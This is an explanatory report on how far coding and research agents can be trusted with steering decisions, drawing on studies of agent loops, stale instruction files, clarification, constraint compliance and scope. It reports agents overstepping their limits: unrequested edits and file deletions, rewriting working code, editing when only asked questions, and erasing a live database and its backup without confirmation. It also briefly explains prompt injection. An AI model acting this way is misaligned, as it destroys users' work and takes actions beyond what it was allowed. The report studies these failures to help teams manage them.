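# Can language models be trusted to steer code bases and research pipelines?

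## How language models are used to write software and run research

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Programmers first used these models as assistants that suggested a few lines of code, which a person copied into a file and ran. Since 2025, many programmers have begun to hand whole tasks to agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, issuing commands and using the results to choose its next step, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Machine-learning researchers also use agents, because much of their experimental work is writing code, running it and reading the results.

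Besides writing code that works, someone has to decide what to build, where it belongs, which settings to use and when the result is good enough. A mistake in any of these decisions affects the work that follows. How far people can leave them to a model depends on how agents operate and how the team catches their errors.

### Code bases, changes and tests

A code base is all the files that make up a piece of software, including the program itself, its tests, its documentation and the scripts that build and run it. To alter it, a developer prepares a set of edits to one or more files, called a change, and usually proposes it to colleagues as a "pull request". Automated tests run and a reviewer reads the edits. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the shared version.

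A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a test of a sorting function might give it 3, 1, 2 and pass if it returns 1, 2, 3. This test doesn't check whether the function is fast enough, or whether the code base already had a sorting function.

Many code bases now also contain an instruction file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with standing rules for agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI first tried to put everything into one large AGENTS.md. The file left less room in the agent's context for the task and the code, and its rules became outdated. The team replaced it with a file of roughly 100 lines that points to other documents in the code base. An agent cannot use information it has no access to, such as a decision recorded only in a chat thread.

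Consider a research team whose code base trains machine-learning models. The team asks an agent to add a new training method (a procedure for adjusting a model's internal numbers to fit data) and to compare it with the method already there. The request has four conditions:

- The agent must keep the public interface, meaning the function names, inputs and outputs on which other people's programs rely.
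- It must leave alone the evaluation code, which scores the trained models.
- It must train both methods equally.
- It must report every run, including the ones that crashed or came out badly.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A program called a scaffold supplies its tools, memory and stopping rules. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and calls its scaffold a "harness". Other agents differ in the details but share the basic cycle.

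First the scaffold assembles a prompt. In Codex this contains general instructions for the model, a list of available tools with descriptions, a note on permissions (which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access, and when it must ask first), the user's standing instructions, and the current folder. The user's request comes last. Each item has a role, which sets how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, then the developer's, then the user's, then the model's own earlier messages.

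The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. For the team's request, the first tool call might be a command to print the file that contains the existing training method. The scaffold executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. With the old method now in its prompt, the model might issue an edit, then a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt too, and the next tool call may be a fix. Later, the model issues commands to launch the training runs and read the scores.

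This loop repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. The message may be a question, but more often it is a report that the work is complete. Control then returns to the person. The basic loop doesn't check the report. For example, if the agent reports that a new method scores two points higher, the loop ends whether or not the comparison was fair. A team that wants a check has to build one into the scaffold or do it afterward.

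Every model also has a context window, which is the maximum amount of text it can handle in one run, counting both input and output. Codex resends the conversation history at each step, so the prompt keeps growing, and a single request can trigger hundreds of tool calls. When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full record with a shorter list of items, and the agent continues from that list. After that, details of an early step reach the model only if the list preserves them or the agent looks them up again.

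### Steering and degrees of delegation

Steering means making the choices that later work depends on, such as the design, the scope, the settings and what to try next, as opposed to carrying out a step that someone else has fully specified. Lopopolo describes this division of labor with the slogan "Humans steer. Agents execute."

In practice, people and language models share both the planning and the execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026, and to list the meaningful decisions in each. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20%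 of the execution decisions.

So the agent was already making nearly a third of the plans, and some of what the study classifies as execution is steering in the sense used here. For example, it counts the choice of programming language as execution, though a team may have to keep using that language for years. In the training comparison, the number of steps each method trains for looks like a detail of execution, but it can determine which method wins.

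In the same sessions, each prompt led Claude to take about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when the person made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Experts in the task got about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. The study left out non-interactive use, in which no person is there to answer questions, so it probably understates how much agents decide overall.

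How much an agent steers depends largely on how much the request leaves open. If the request is to change a default value from 10 to 20, the agent has very little to decide. A request for a whole feature leaves far more to the agent. The request to add and compare a training method fixes the goal and four conditions, but the agent still has to choose where the new code goes, what settings each method gets and when the comparison is finished. With an open research question, such as "find a better way to train these models", the agent also has to choose what to try, which results to believe and when to give up on an idea.

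*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, compares these degrees to the stages of an engineer's career. A beginner gets a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing an export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic reports that Claude can work out the method for an underspecified engineering problem, but that large gaps remain in its judgment about which goals to choose. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months.

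Some teams already routinely use language models to build whole features from a single prompt. Lopopolo writes that by February 2026, Codex could reproduce a reported bug in the OpenAI team's code base, write a fix, try it out in the running application, open a pull request, respond to comments and merge the change, turning to a person only when the work required judgment. Lopopolo adds that this depends heavily on how the team had built that code base, and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment.

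*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the research. An agent that only proposes ideas can qualify, as can one that goes from idea to finished manuscript. Even in ambitious projects, people tend to make some of the steering decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

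### How much code models write at AI companies

Companies that develop language models also use them heavily. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base in May 2026, measured in lines merged to production, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, states that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the code base in September 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing does not define a "contribution" or show how much of the code reaches production without human edits.

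At Google, about 75% of new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, gave these figures in a blog post quoted in Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*. OpenAI's researchers have published usage data in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that nearly everyone at the company uses Codex, and that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025.

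Verdict, a trade publication, reported a higher figure, that "pretty much 100%" of the code at Anthropic was AI-generated. The claim comes from a post on X on January 27, 2026 by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune's article on the post, reports that the 100% referred to Cherny's own code, none of which he had written by hand for more than two months. One engineer's post is weak evidence about a whole company, and four months later Anthropic's own count for production code was "more than 80%".

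Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, though not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that models wrote roughly 50% of merged lines on average across the company.

All of these percentages measure who wrote the code, but not who steered the work. An engineer who specifies every function and one who types a single sentence and accepts the result can both end up with code that is 100% AI-written.

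### What trust depends on

Trusting an agent with a task means building on its result without redoing the work. The volume of code makes some of this trust unavoidable. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Lopopolo's team ran short of human time for quality checks. That team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. Human review was optional, and agents did nearly all of the reviewing.

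Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how often the agent fails at that kind of task and which of its mistakes the checks catch. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets one change in 20 wrong and that tests and reviews catch nine out of 10 of those. Then one change in 200 enters the code base with a mistake, or seven or eight out of 1,500.

Seven or eight silent faults might be a nuisance in the OpenAI team's product, which had internal users and a few outside testers, but they would be more serious in a bank's payment system. Lopopolo defends light checks by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and says the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produces code slowly. The argument also depends on errors being visible and reversible.

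Research often fails the first of those conditions, because a wrong conclusion about two training methods looks just like a right one, whereas users complain about a broken button. Ding and colleagues argue that claims from research agents are easiest to trust when something other than the model judges the results, such as a proof checker or a program that scores each candidate solution. Without such a check, readers need records of the work. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

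The four conditions on the training comparison differ in how easy they are to check. The team can see within seconds whether the agent changed the evaluation code by comparing the files before and after. Tests can call each function in the public interface, but they will miss a change in behavior that nobody wrote a test for. To check whether the agent reported every run, the team needs logs that the agent could not edit or leave out. Equal training is the hardest to check because the request does not define it. It could mean the same number of steps, the same computing time or the same effort spent on tuning the settings, and which method wins may depend on the definition. If the agent picks a definition and the team never notices, the team may adopt the worse method and train its next models with it.

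## Requirements left unstated and changes nobody asked for

The request to add a training method and compare it with the old one doesn't specify what counts as equal training for the two methods, whether the documentation needs an update, or whether the agent may install packages or delete old results to free disk space. No request covers every such detail, so the agent has to infer what else the team requires and what the team wants left alone.

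Whether an addition is an unstated requirement or an unwanted change depends on context. ezyang, in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, imagines asking an agent for a command-line calculator and getting a short script along with a test suite, a crash-reporting system and a telemetry subsystem (which sends usage data back to the developer). For a personal script, these additions would be absurd. But the same request could come from someone who plans to release the calculator to users, and then leaving out the tests would be negligent. Telemetry would still be wrong for an open-source program that only runs locally.

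In real work, coding agents both misread incomplete requests and make changes nobody asked for. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026, using a model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 27% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those cases the request had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of separate pages. In 10% of all the episodes, the agent had done more than the developer asked. These percentages are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions, and they exclude mistakes that developers fixed silently or never noticed.

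### Where agents find the missing information

When a request leaves a requirement unstated, an agent can look for it in the project's instruction files and the existing code. Suppose the request doesn't specify how a program should report its progress. CLAUDE.md may contain a rule, and the existing modules show what the team does in practice. If the agent finds nothing in either place, it falls back on habits the model acquired in training.

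An agent's habits can be wrong for the project. Tang and colleagues describe agents that refused to call an available model because their knowledge was out of date, and agents that added checks for unusual inputs to scripts the developer had asked to keep minimal. Only about 2% of episodes had this cause, but the category covers only defaults that contradicted an explicit preference. When the developer hasn't stated a preference and the agent follows its habit, the developer may not realize there was a choice to make.

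These sources also carry different weight. The scaffold passes an instruction file to the model as part of a user message, but the model sees existing code only as tool output, after opening a file. Companies train models to prioritize instructions over tool output to prevent prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or file, hoping an agent will obey it. When the instruction file is out of date, the same training can lead the model to follow it over the existing code.

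### When the instruction file and the code disagree

Teams often write an instruction file once and never update it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company code bases in which 74% of the configuration files for AI tools had never changed since they were added. Instruction files can go out of date even in active projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one file for agents still gave the version as 18 for 13 days.

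Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see what agents do in this situation. In each one, the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file prescribed another. In one project, for example, the instructions were to report progress with the print command, while every existing module used a logging system. Other conflicts affected how the program worked, such as how it stored amounts of money or signaled errors. The agents had to add a feature that involved four or five of these choices, and the request didn't mention conventions. Across the projects, each convention appeared sometimes in the existing code and sometimes in the instruction file, so a model's general preference for logging, say, could not bias the result.

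The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the existing code in 4.2% (7.5% for Claude Code and 0.8% for Codex CLI). The remaining choices matched neither.

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but it had usually followed the file anyway. One reply described the existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 of the 80, it rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, although the request was only for a new feature. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

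Xu and Wu repeated the experiment with a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation, and to list the inconsistencies in the final reply. They added it to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. Agreement with the code rose to 91.4%, the rewrites stopped, and the share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

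This fix is easy to apply, but it suits projects where the file is always the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. When a team is halfway through a migration, the code is the outdated source. If the team has just decided to replace print with logging and has added the new rule to CLAUDE.md, most of its code still uses print, and the extra sentence would direct the agent to keep using it. The evidence for the cause is also indirect. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to the ranking of instructions above tool output, and the effect of the sentence fits that explanation, but a direct instruction about this conflict would probably have worked whatever the cause.

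### Project norms that the request omits

Even an up-to-date instruction file won't contain all of a project's norms for writing, testing and documenting changes. Contributors have to pick up many of them from scattered documents or from the code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified 160 such norms in six Python projects and checked whether agents complied with them on 121 tasks.

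One of the projects was Jinja, a library that generates text from templates. Its contribution guide requires every code change to include an entry in the changelog, the public list of changes. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added a requested option to Jinja, wrote tests and updated the function's description. Its work passed all 171 functional checks, but it didn't add a changelog entry, which the request hadn't mentioned.

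A more serious failure occurred in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units a language model processes. Tiktoken's existing code repairs certain characters that its encoder cannot accept. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash added a second code path to the same encoder but left out the repair. All 18 functional checks passed here too.

Without extra guidance, the agents met 43–52% of the norms that the request omitted, depending on the model. Counting all norms, stated or not, they met 88–96% of those about how the program behaves but only 25–34% of those about accompanying work such as tests, documentation and changelog entries. This makes sense, because making a feature work often satisfies norms about behavior but doesn't require a changelog entry.

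He and colleagues also built a tool, RepoNorm, that collects a project's norms before any task begins. It extracts rules from documents and configuration files, infers others from patterns in the code, and looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, for example, several functions return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty. The tool found other functions that don't, such as the one that adds up a list, so it narrowed the norm to functions that select a single element. The agent gets the accepted norms as files organized by folder.

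With RepoNorm, the agents met only 50–61% of the omitted norms. General documentation written by another tool, CodeWiki, made almost no difference, so a list of specific obligations helps more than a description of the project. At most 8% of the solutions passed every functional test and met every applicable norm. All three models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may do better. Putting every norm into the request would not easily solve the problem, because compliance falls as the number of stated constraints grows.

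### Whether agents ask

Sometimes the missing information isn't in any file. For example, only the team knows what it means by "equal training", so the agent has to ask.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice when they need to ask for clarification. Annotators took tasks that models could usually solve and introduced three to five gaps into each by removing necessary details, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. The agent could question a simulated colleague, which answered only questions that targeted one of the gaps. With full information, four models passed 67–85% of the software tasks within three attempts. They passed 1–9% when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

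The drop is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. In the software tasks, the models resolved between 24% and 36% of the gaps. An agent with an independent 36% chance of resolving each of four gaps would resolve all four in fewer than 2% of attempts. The models did ask some useful questions, but far too few. All four models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro) now have newer versions.

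Most of the gaps become visible only once the work is under way. In database tasks from the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task. An agent that asked all its questions before looking at anything would therefore miss most of them.

Newer models do much better when their instructions tell them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each paying at least $4,000 in total, into tasks that begin with an incomplete request. The agent could inspect the files and question a simulated client for as many rounds as it chose. It then had to build the software without further help.

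GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. Missing information lowered its pass rate by 69 percentage points, and asking questions recovered 43 of them. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the nine models after asking questions, at 67%. The researchers didn't run it with the complete requirements, so it's unclear how many of its failures came from information it never obtained.

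Even after the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the models gave a wrong answer about it 3–6% of the time when Li and colleagues quizzed them separately on what the client wanted. The client was also a language model that had the full requirements, and a second model checked its replies. A real client is likely to be less consistent. The instructions required the agents to ask questions, so the study measured how well they can question a client but not how often they would do so unprompted.

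An agent can also ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified software tasks, notes that extra questions take up the user's time and can fill the model's context with irrelevant information. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing questions whose answers would change the program's behavior. On a benchmark of ambiguous programming problems, the method was better at balancing the need to ask necessary questions against the need to avoid unnecessary ones than Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, using the same model. By this standard, the agent in the training comparison should ask what equal training means, but should name a temporary file without asking.

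### Doing more than the request

Agents sometimes start editing when the user has only asked a question. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real Claude Code sessions partway. One model then took over as the agent, and another played the user and asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. In one session, the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek V4 Pro made the change and reported that it was feasible.

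Some of these edits were harmless. A human reviewer checked 10 cases and disagreed with the automatic judge on three, all of which involved only comments or documents.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, measured a wider range of violations. Their benchmark contains about 7,400 narrow tasks from 115 real projects, such as completing one function, moving a file or running a test, and it tracks 11 kinds of misbehavior:

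- Four concern code: invalid syntax, changes to the surrounding code, changes to a function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs), and changes to text or code that the agent should have preserved.
- Four concern files: creating, changing or deleting files without a request to do so, and failing to read the right ones.
- Two concern the system: unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, and excessive use of resources.
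- One is failure to do the task itself.

A program detects most of the code and file violations by comparing the project before and after the run. For the other four measures (reading files, the environment, resources and task success), a language model judges the agent's log. This judge agreed with human annotators in 92–97% of sampled cases, except on task success, where it agreed in 72%.

The paper's headline figures are 98.5% for misreading the files a task depends on, 53% for compromising the environment and 50.5% for altering the user's input. Each comes from one combination of agent and model on one type of task, and the 50.5% isn't the highest rate in its category. Results varied widely across the 10 combinations tested.

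| Violation | Type of task | Range across 10 combinations | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reading the right files | Running or testing a function | 51–98.5% | Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Not reading the right files | Writing code | 22–33% | OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Altering a function's supplied description | Writing code | 2–59% | OpenHands with GPT-5 |
| Creating unrequested files | Running or testing a function | 2.5–79% | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
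| Changing the environment unnecessarily | Running or testing a function | 0.5–53% | OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Deleting files without a request | Managing files | 3.5–24% | smolagents with GPT-5 |
| Changing a function's signature | All types | 0–4.5% | smolagents with Gemini 2.5 Flash |

The violations also range in severity, from leaving behind a test script to deleting the wrong file, which can destroy someone's work. The first category includes reading more files than necessary. Changes to signatures were rare, which is reassuring for the team that wants its public interface kept. The models all date from 2025, so current models may have quite different rates.

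Both the model and the scaffold affect these rates. When Do and colleagues added rules against the misbehaviors to the prompt, the average rate barely changed. They then combined written guidelines with narrow tools selected for each task, such as one that can modify only a single function. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the average rate from 12.8% to 6.1% for smolagents and from 18.2% to 12.3% for OpenHands. OpenHands improved less, partly because the agent could still make unrequested changes through its general file editor and command line.

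Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found an even larger difference between scaffolds. They wrote 500 harmless requests, each of which gave the agent a chance to do damage by doing more than it was asked. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files and the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took at least one out-of-scope action in 27.7% of the scenarios when it ran in Claude Code, but in 1.1% when it ran in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The tests ran with permission checks disabled, so in ordinary use a person might have stopped some of these actions. OpenHands did poorly on several of Do and colleagues' measures, which count almost any extra change, so neither study alone is a sound basis for ranking scaffolds.

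### Stating what is off limits

A team can also tell the agent what it may touch. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated the permitted scope. The agent overstepped in 0–4% of runs when the request stated the scope, depending on the model, and in 16–21% when it didn't. The benefit was much smaller in a broader set of scenarios that also varied the wording, the files and other features. For one model, GLM-4.6, it shrank from 17 percentage points to under three.

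Writing such a statement for every task takes time, and the person making the request may not know which files matter. In *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested automatically generated statements, which they call boundary contracts. Before the coding agent starts, a second agent uses prepared information about the code base to sort the relevant files into four roles: files the coding agent may edit, files it may only inspect, files it must include in the change, and protected files it must leave alone. For the training comparison, a contract could protect the evaluation code and require new tests.

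In a pilot at one company, a Codex-based agent attempted 40 maintenance tasks with and without a contract. With a contract, the number of fully acceptable changes rose from 9 to 18. Edits outside the expected files fell from 56 to 22, and expected edits that the agent missed fell from 62 to 34.

The contracts may have reduced extra edits only by helping the agent find the right files. To check this, the researchers looked at the 21 tasks in which both versions edited at least one file in common, and extra edits still fell from 29 to 9. That suggests the contracts had a further effect, though the two versions may have differed in which other files they read.

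The pilot is small. The researchers ran each task once per condition and judged the changes by review, without running the full test suite. Even with a contract, more than half of the changes were unacceptable, in some cases because the contract was too narrow. The contract was only advice, so the agent could still edit a protected file. Eun and colleagues suggest that the tools could refuse such edits, but they didn't test this.

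### A deleted production database

Most unwanted edits are easy to reverse, but some actions are not. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case at PocketOS, a startup, in which a Cursor coding agent running a Claude model erased the company's live database during a migration. The agent also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume. According to Jer Crane of PocketOS, whose account they cite, this took nine seconds. The agent did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion. Qu and colleagues also mention a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in July 2025.

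The PocketOS case shows that this kind of failure can happen in a real business. The agent could delete live data without waiting for approval, and the backup wasn't separate from the original. One case can't show how common such failures are, because uneventful migrations don't make the news. It also can't show whether a different model would have done the same thing.

Tang and colleagues classified the damage in each of their 16,118 episodes. About 90% did no harm beyond extra work for the developer and lost trust. Eleven, or about one for every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work that nobody had saved there. The estimate is shaky because the model that rated severity matched human experts on only 64% of a test sample, and the sessions come from developers who share their logs publicly. Still,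 at the same rate, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a week would have about five such incidents a week. Agents that run unattended may do more damage, because developers were present to object in these sessions, and agents corrected themselves without prompting in only 3% of the problems whose outcome was logged.

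## Why compliance falls as constraints accumulate

Agents respect a limit more often when the request states it, so a team has good reason to write its rules down. But when the list is long, an agent that follows nearly every rule can still break at least one on most tasks, and its chance of following any particular rule tends to drop as the list grows.

A constraint limits how an agent may do its work, for example by specifying which files it may change or which database it must use. Researchers measure compliance in two ways. The per-constraint rate is the share of constraints that the agent meets. The all-constraint rate is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every constraint. In a long conversation, this second rate is calculated per turn, which is one user message and the work that follows.

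An agent's per-constraint rate can be far higher than its all-constraint rate. Suppose an agent carries out 10 tasks with 10 constraints each and breaks 10 constraints in total. Its per-constraint rate is 90%. Its all-constraint rate is also 90% if it broke all 10 in a single task, but zero if it broke one in every task.

### The product rule

Real failures usually fall between these extremes. The simplest assumption is that they are independent, so breaking one constraint doesn't change the agent's chance of breaking another. Under that assumption, an agent that meets each constraint with probability p meets all k constraints with probability p^k.

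An agent that meets each constraint 95% of the time would meet all four conditions on the training comparison in about 81% of attempts. It would meet all of 13 constraints in 51% of attempts, and all of 30 in 21%. To meet all 13 in 90% of tasks, it would need to meet each one about 99.2% of the time, which means missing about one constraint in 120 instead of one in 20.

When constraints differ in difficulty, multiplying their separate compliance rates gives an estimate of how often a model will follow all of them. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports such rates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on six style rules for code. Tested on one rule at a time, the model always included a license notice, indented correctly and described its functions. It followed a rule about comparisons 99.2% of the time, the limit on line length 86.8% of the time, and the rule on the length of variable names 79.4%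 of the time. Multiplying all six rates gives 68%, and the last two rules account for nearly all of the loss. A team with a similar list would gain more from fixing those two rules than from removing three easy ones.

The calculation assumes that the agent's compliance rate for each rule stays the same when all the rules appear together. In practice these rates fall, so a longer list gives the agent more rules to break and makes it more likely to break each one.

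### Short writing tasks with up to 12 constraints

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured both effects. The benchmark gives a model a topic and one to 12 constraints. One request asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A program checks each of the 36 types of constraint, so no model has to judge the answers. Vasileva ran 15 models on 4,527 such requests.

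Averaged over all the models, the per-constraint rate closely followed the formula 72.0% × 0.922^(k−1), where k is the number of constraints. Models met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each further constraint reduced the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time and met all eight in only 5.7% of their answers. Vasileva fitted the formula to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

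Models varied widely. Vasileva recorded the smallest number of constraints at which each model met all of them less than half the time. That number was seven for GPT-5.5 (the best of the 15 models), six for Claude Opus 4.7, and three or fewer for 12 others.

Compliance generally fell fastest for constraints that a model had to track throughout the answer, such as counts and orderings. Models almost always produced an exact number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but they did so only 40% of the time across all the requests that included it. Compliance with a ban on a particular word fell only from 98% to 90%.

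Vasileva tested whether particular constraints interfere with each other by calculating how strongly failures were correlated for 601 pairs of constraints. The average correlation was 0.067, where zero means that two failures are unrelated and one means that they always occur together. The strongest correlations arose where two constraints depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that involves counting sentences. Since few pairs conflict, a team can't avoid the decline by choosing compatible constraints.

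Applying the product rule to the pooled average still doesn't give a reliable forecast. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, but 5.7% of answers met all eight constraints. The average mixes models that met 80% of their constraints with models that met 16%, and the stronger models presumably produced most of the perfect answers.

Vasileva then tried three remedies on three models each:

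- Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference.
- Asking it to check and revise its answer raised the all-constraint rate by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and by nothing for Claude Opus 4.7.
- Generating five answers and counting a success if any of them met every constraint let models handle one or two more constraints. This was about two-fifths of the gain that five independent attempts would have produced, because a model tended to repeat the same failure.

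The third remedy also needs something outside the model to pick out the good answer. That is easy when a program can check every constraint, but much harder when the constraint is to train two methods equally.

These tasks involved short pieces of writing rather than code, and the constraints were artificial. The models wrote each answer in one go, whereas a coding agent can run a checking tool, read the errors and try again. The limit on output length also affected the scores. When Vasileva raised it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that models process), Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second. The exact thresholds therefore don't apply to software, but the same gap between the two rates appears there too.

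### Constraints in real code bases

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) added 2,836 constraints to 358 tasks from 23 real software projects, or about eight per task. Each task was to change existing code, and a typical set of constraints might require the agent to edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting back. Another 600 checks covered the relations between constraints, such as whether the agent did two things in the right order. Programs and a language model checked the final code and the log of the agent's actions.

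Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source coding agent, performed best of the 19 combinations of model and scaffold. It met 70.1% of the constraints and passed every check on 19.0% of the tasks. It solved the underlying problem in 43.6% of the tasks, so in at least 24.6% of all tasks it delivered working code but failed one or more checks.

The agents did best on constraints they could meet by not doing something. On average, they met 72% of constraints on dependencies (the outside packages a program uses), 69% on security and 67% on the scope of the change, but 57% on testing, 50% on workflow and 41% on reporting. When constraints had to be carried out in a particular order, the agents got the whole sequence right 47% of the time. In the training comparison, the team should therefore worry more about the instruction to report every run than about the ban on touching the evaluation code.

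*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on longer collaborations. In each of 100 software projects, a user added features and changed requirements over about seven turns. A file of project rules applied throughout, and the user's messages added further constraints, for an average of 13 per turn. GLM-5.2, the best model, met 80.4% of the constraints but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns.

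Compliance declined as the projects went on. GLM-5.2 met 85.8% of the constraints in the first two turns and 76.1% in the ninth and tenth. The share of fully compliant turns fell from 27.6% to 2.6%. Later turns have both a longer conversation behind them and more constraints in force, and these figures don't separate the two effects. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes SEQUOR, a study of ordinary conversations that helps separate them. Over 50 turns, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11%, and with several at once by more than 38%. So longer conversations reduce compliance even when there is only one constraint, and reduce it more when there are several.

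The models also followed changed instructions less reliably than new ones. If a user first asks for two-space indentation and later for four, both instructions remain in the conversation and the model has to act on the second. Wen and colleagues suggest that the old instruction interferes. Compliance fell less over time for rules in the project file than for rules in the user's messages, which is a reason to move lasting constraints into that file, provided someone keeps it current.

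The scaffold also affected compliance. GLM-5.2's per-constraint rate fell only slightly, from 80.4% in Claude Code to 76.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent, but its share of fully compliant turns fell by almost half, from 12.7% to 6.7%. The product rule predicts a drop of about this proportion, because a small loss on each constraint compounds across 13 constraints.

### Why failures cluster

In both benchmarks, agents met every constraint more often than would be expected if failures were independent. The table compares the observed rates with a rough prediction, which raises the per-constraint compliance rate to the power of the average number of constraints.

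| Benchmark | Model | Per-constraint rate | Average number of constraints | Predicted all-constraint rate | Observed all-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | Claude Opus 4.8 (Cline) | 70.1% | 7.9 per task | 6% | 19.0% |
| ANCHOR | GPT-5.4 (Cline) | 64.3% | 7.9 per task | 3% | 12.0% |
| MTAC-IFBench | GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 13.0 per turn | 6% | 12.7% |
| MTAC-IFBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 13.0 per turn | 4% | 8.7% |
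| MTAC-IFBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 13.0 per turn | 1% | 11.1% |

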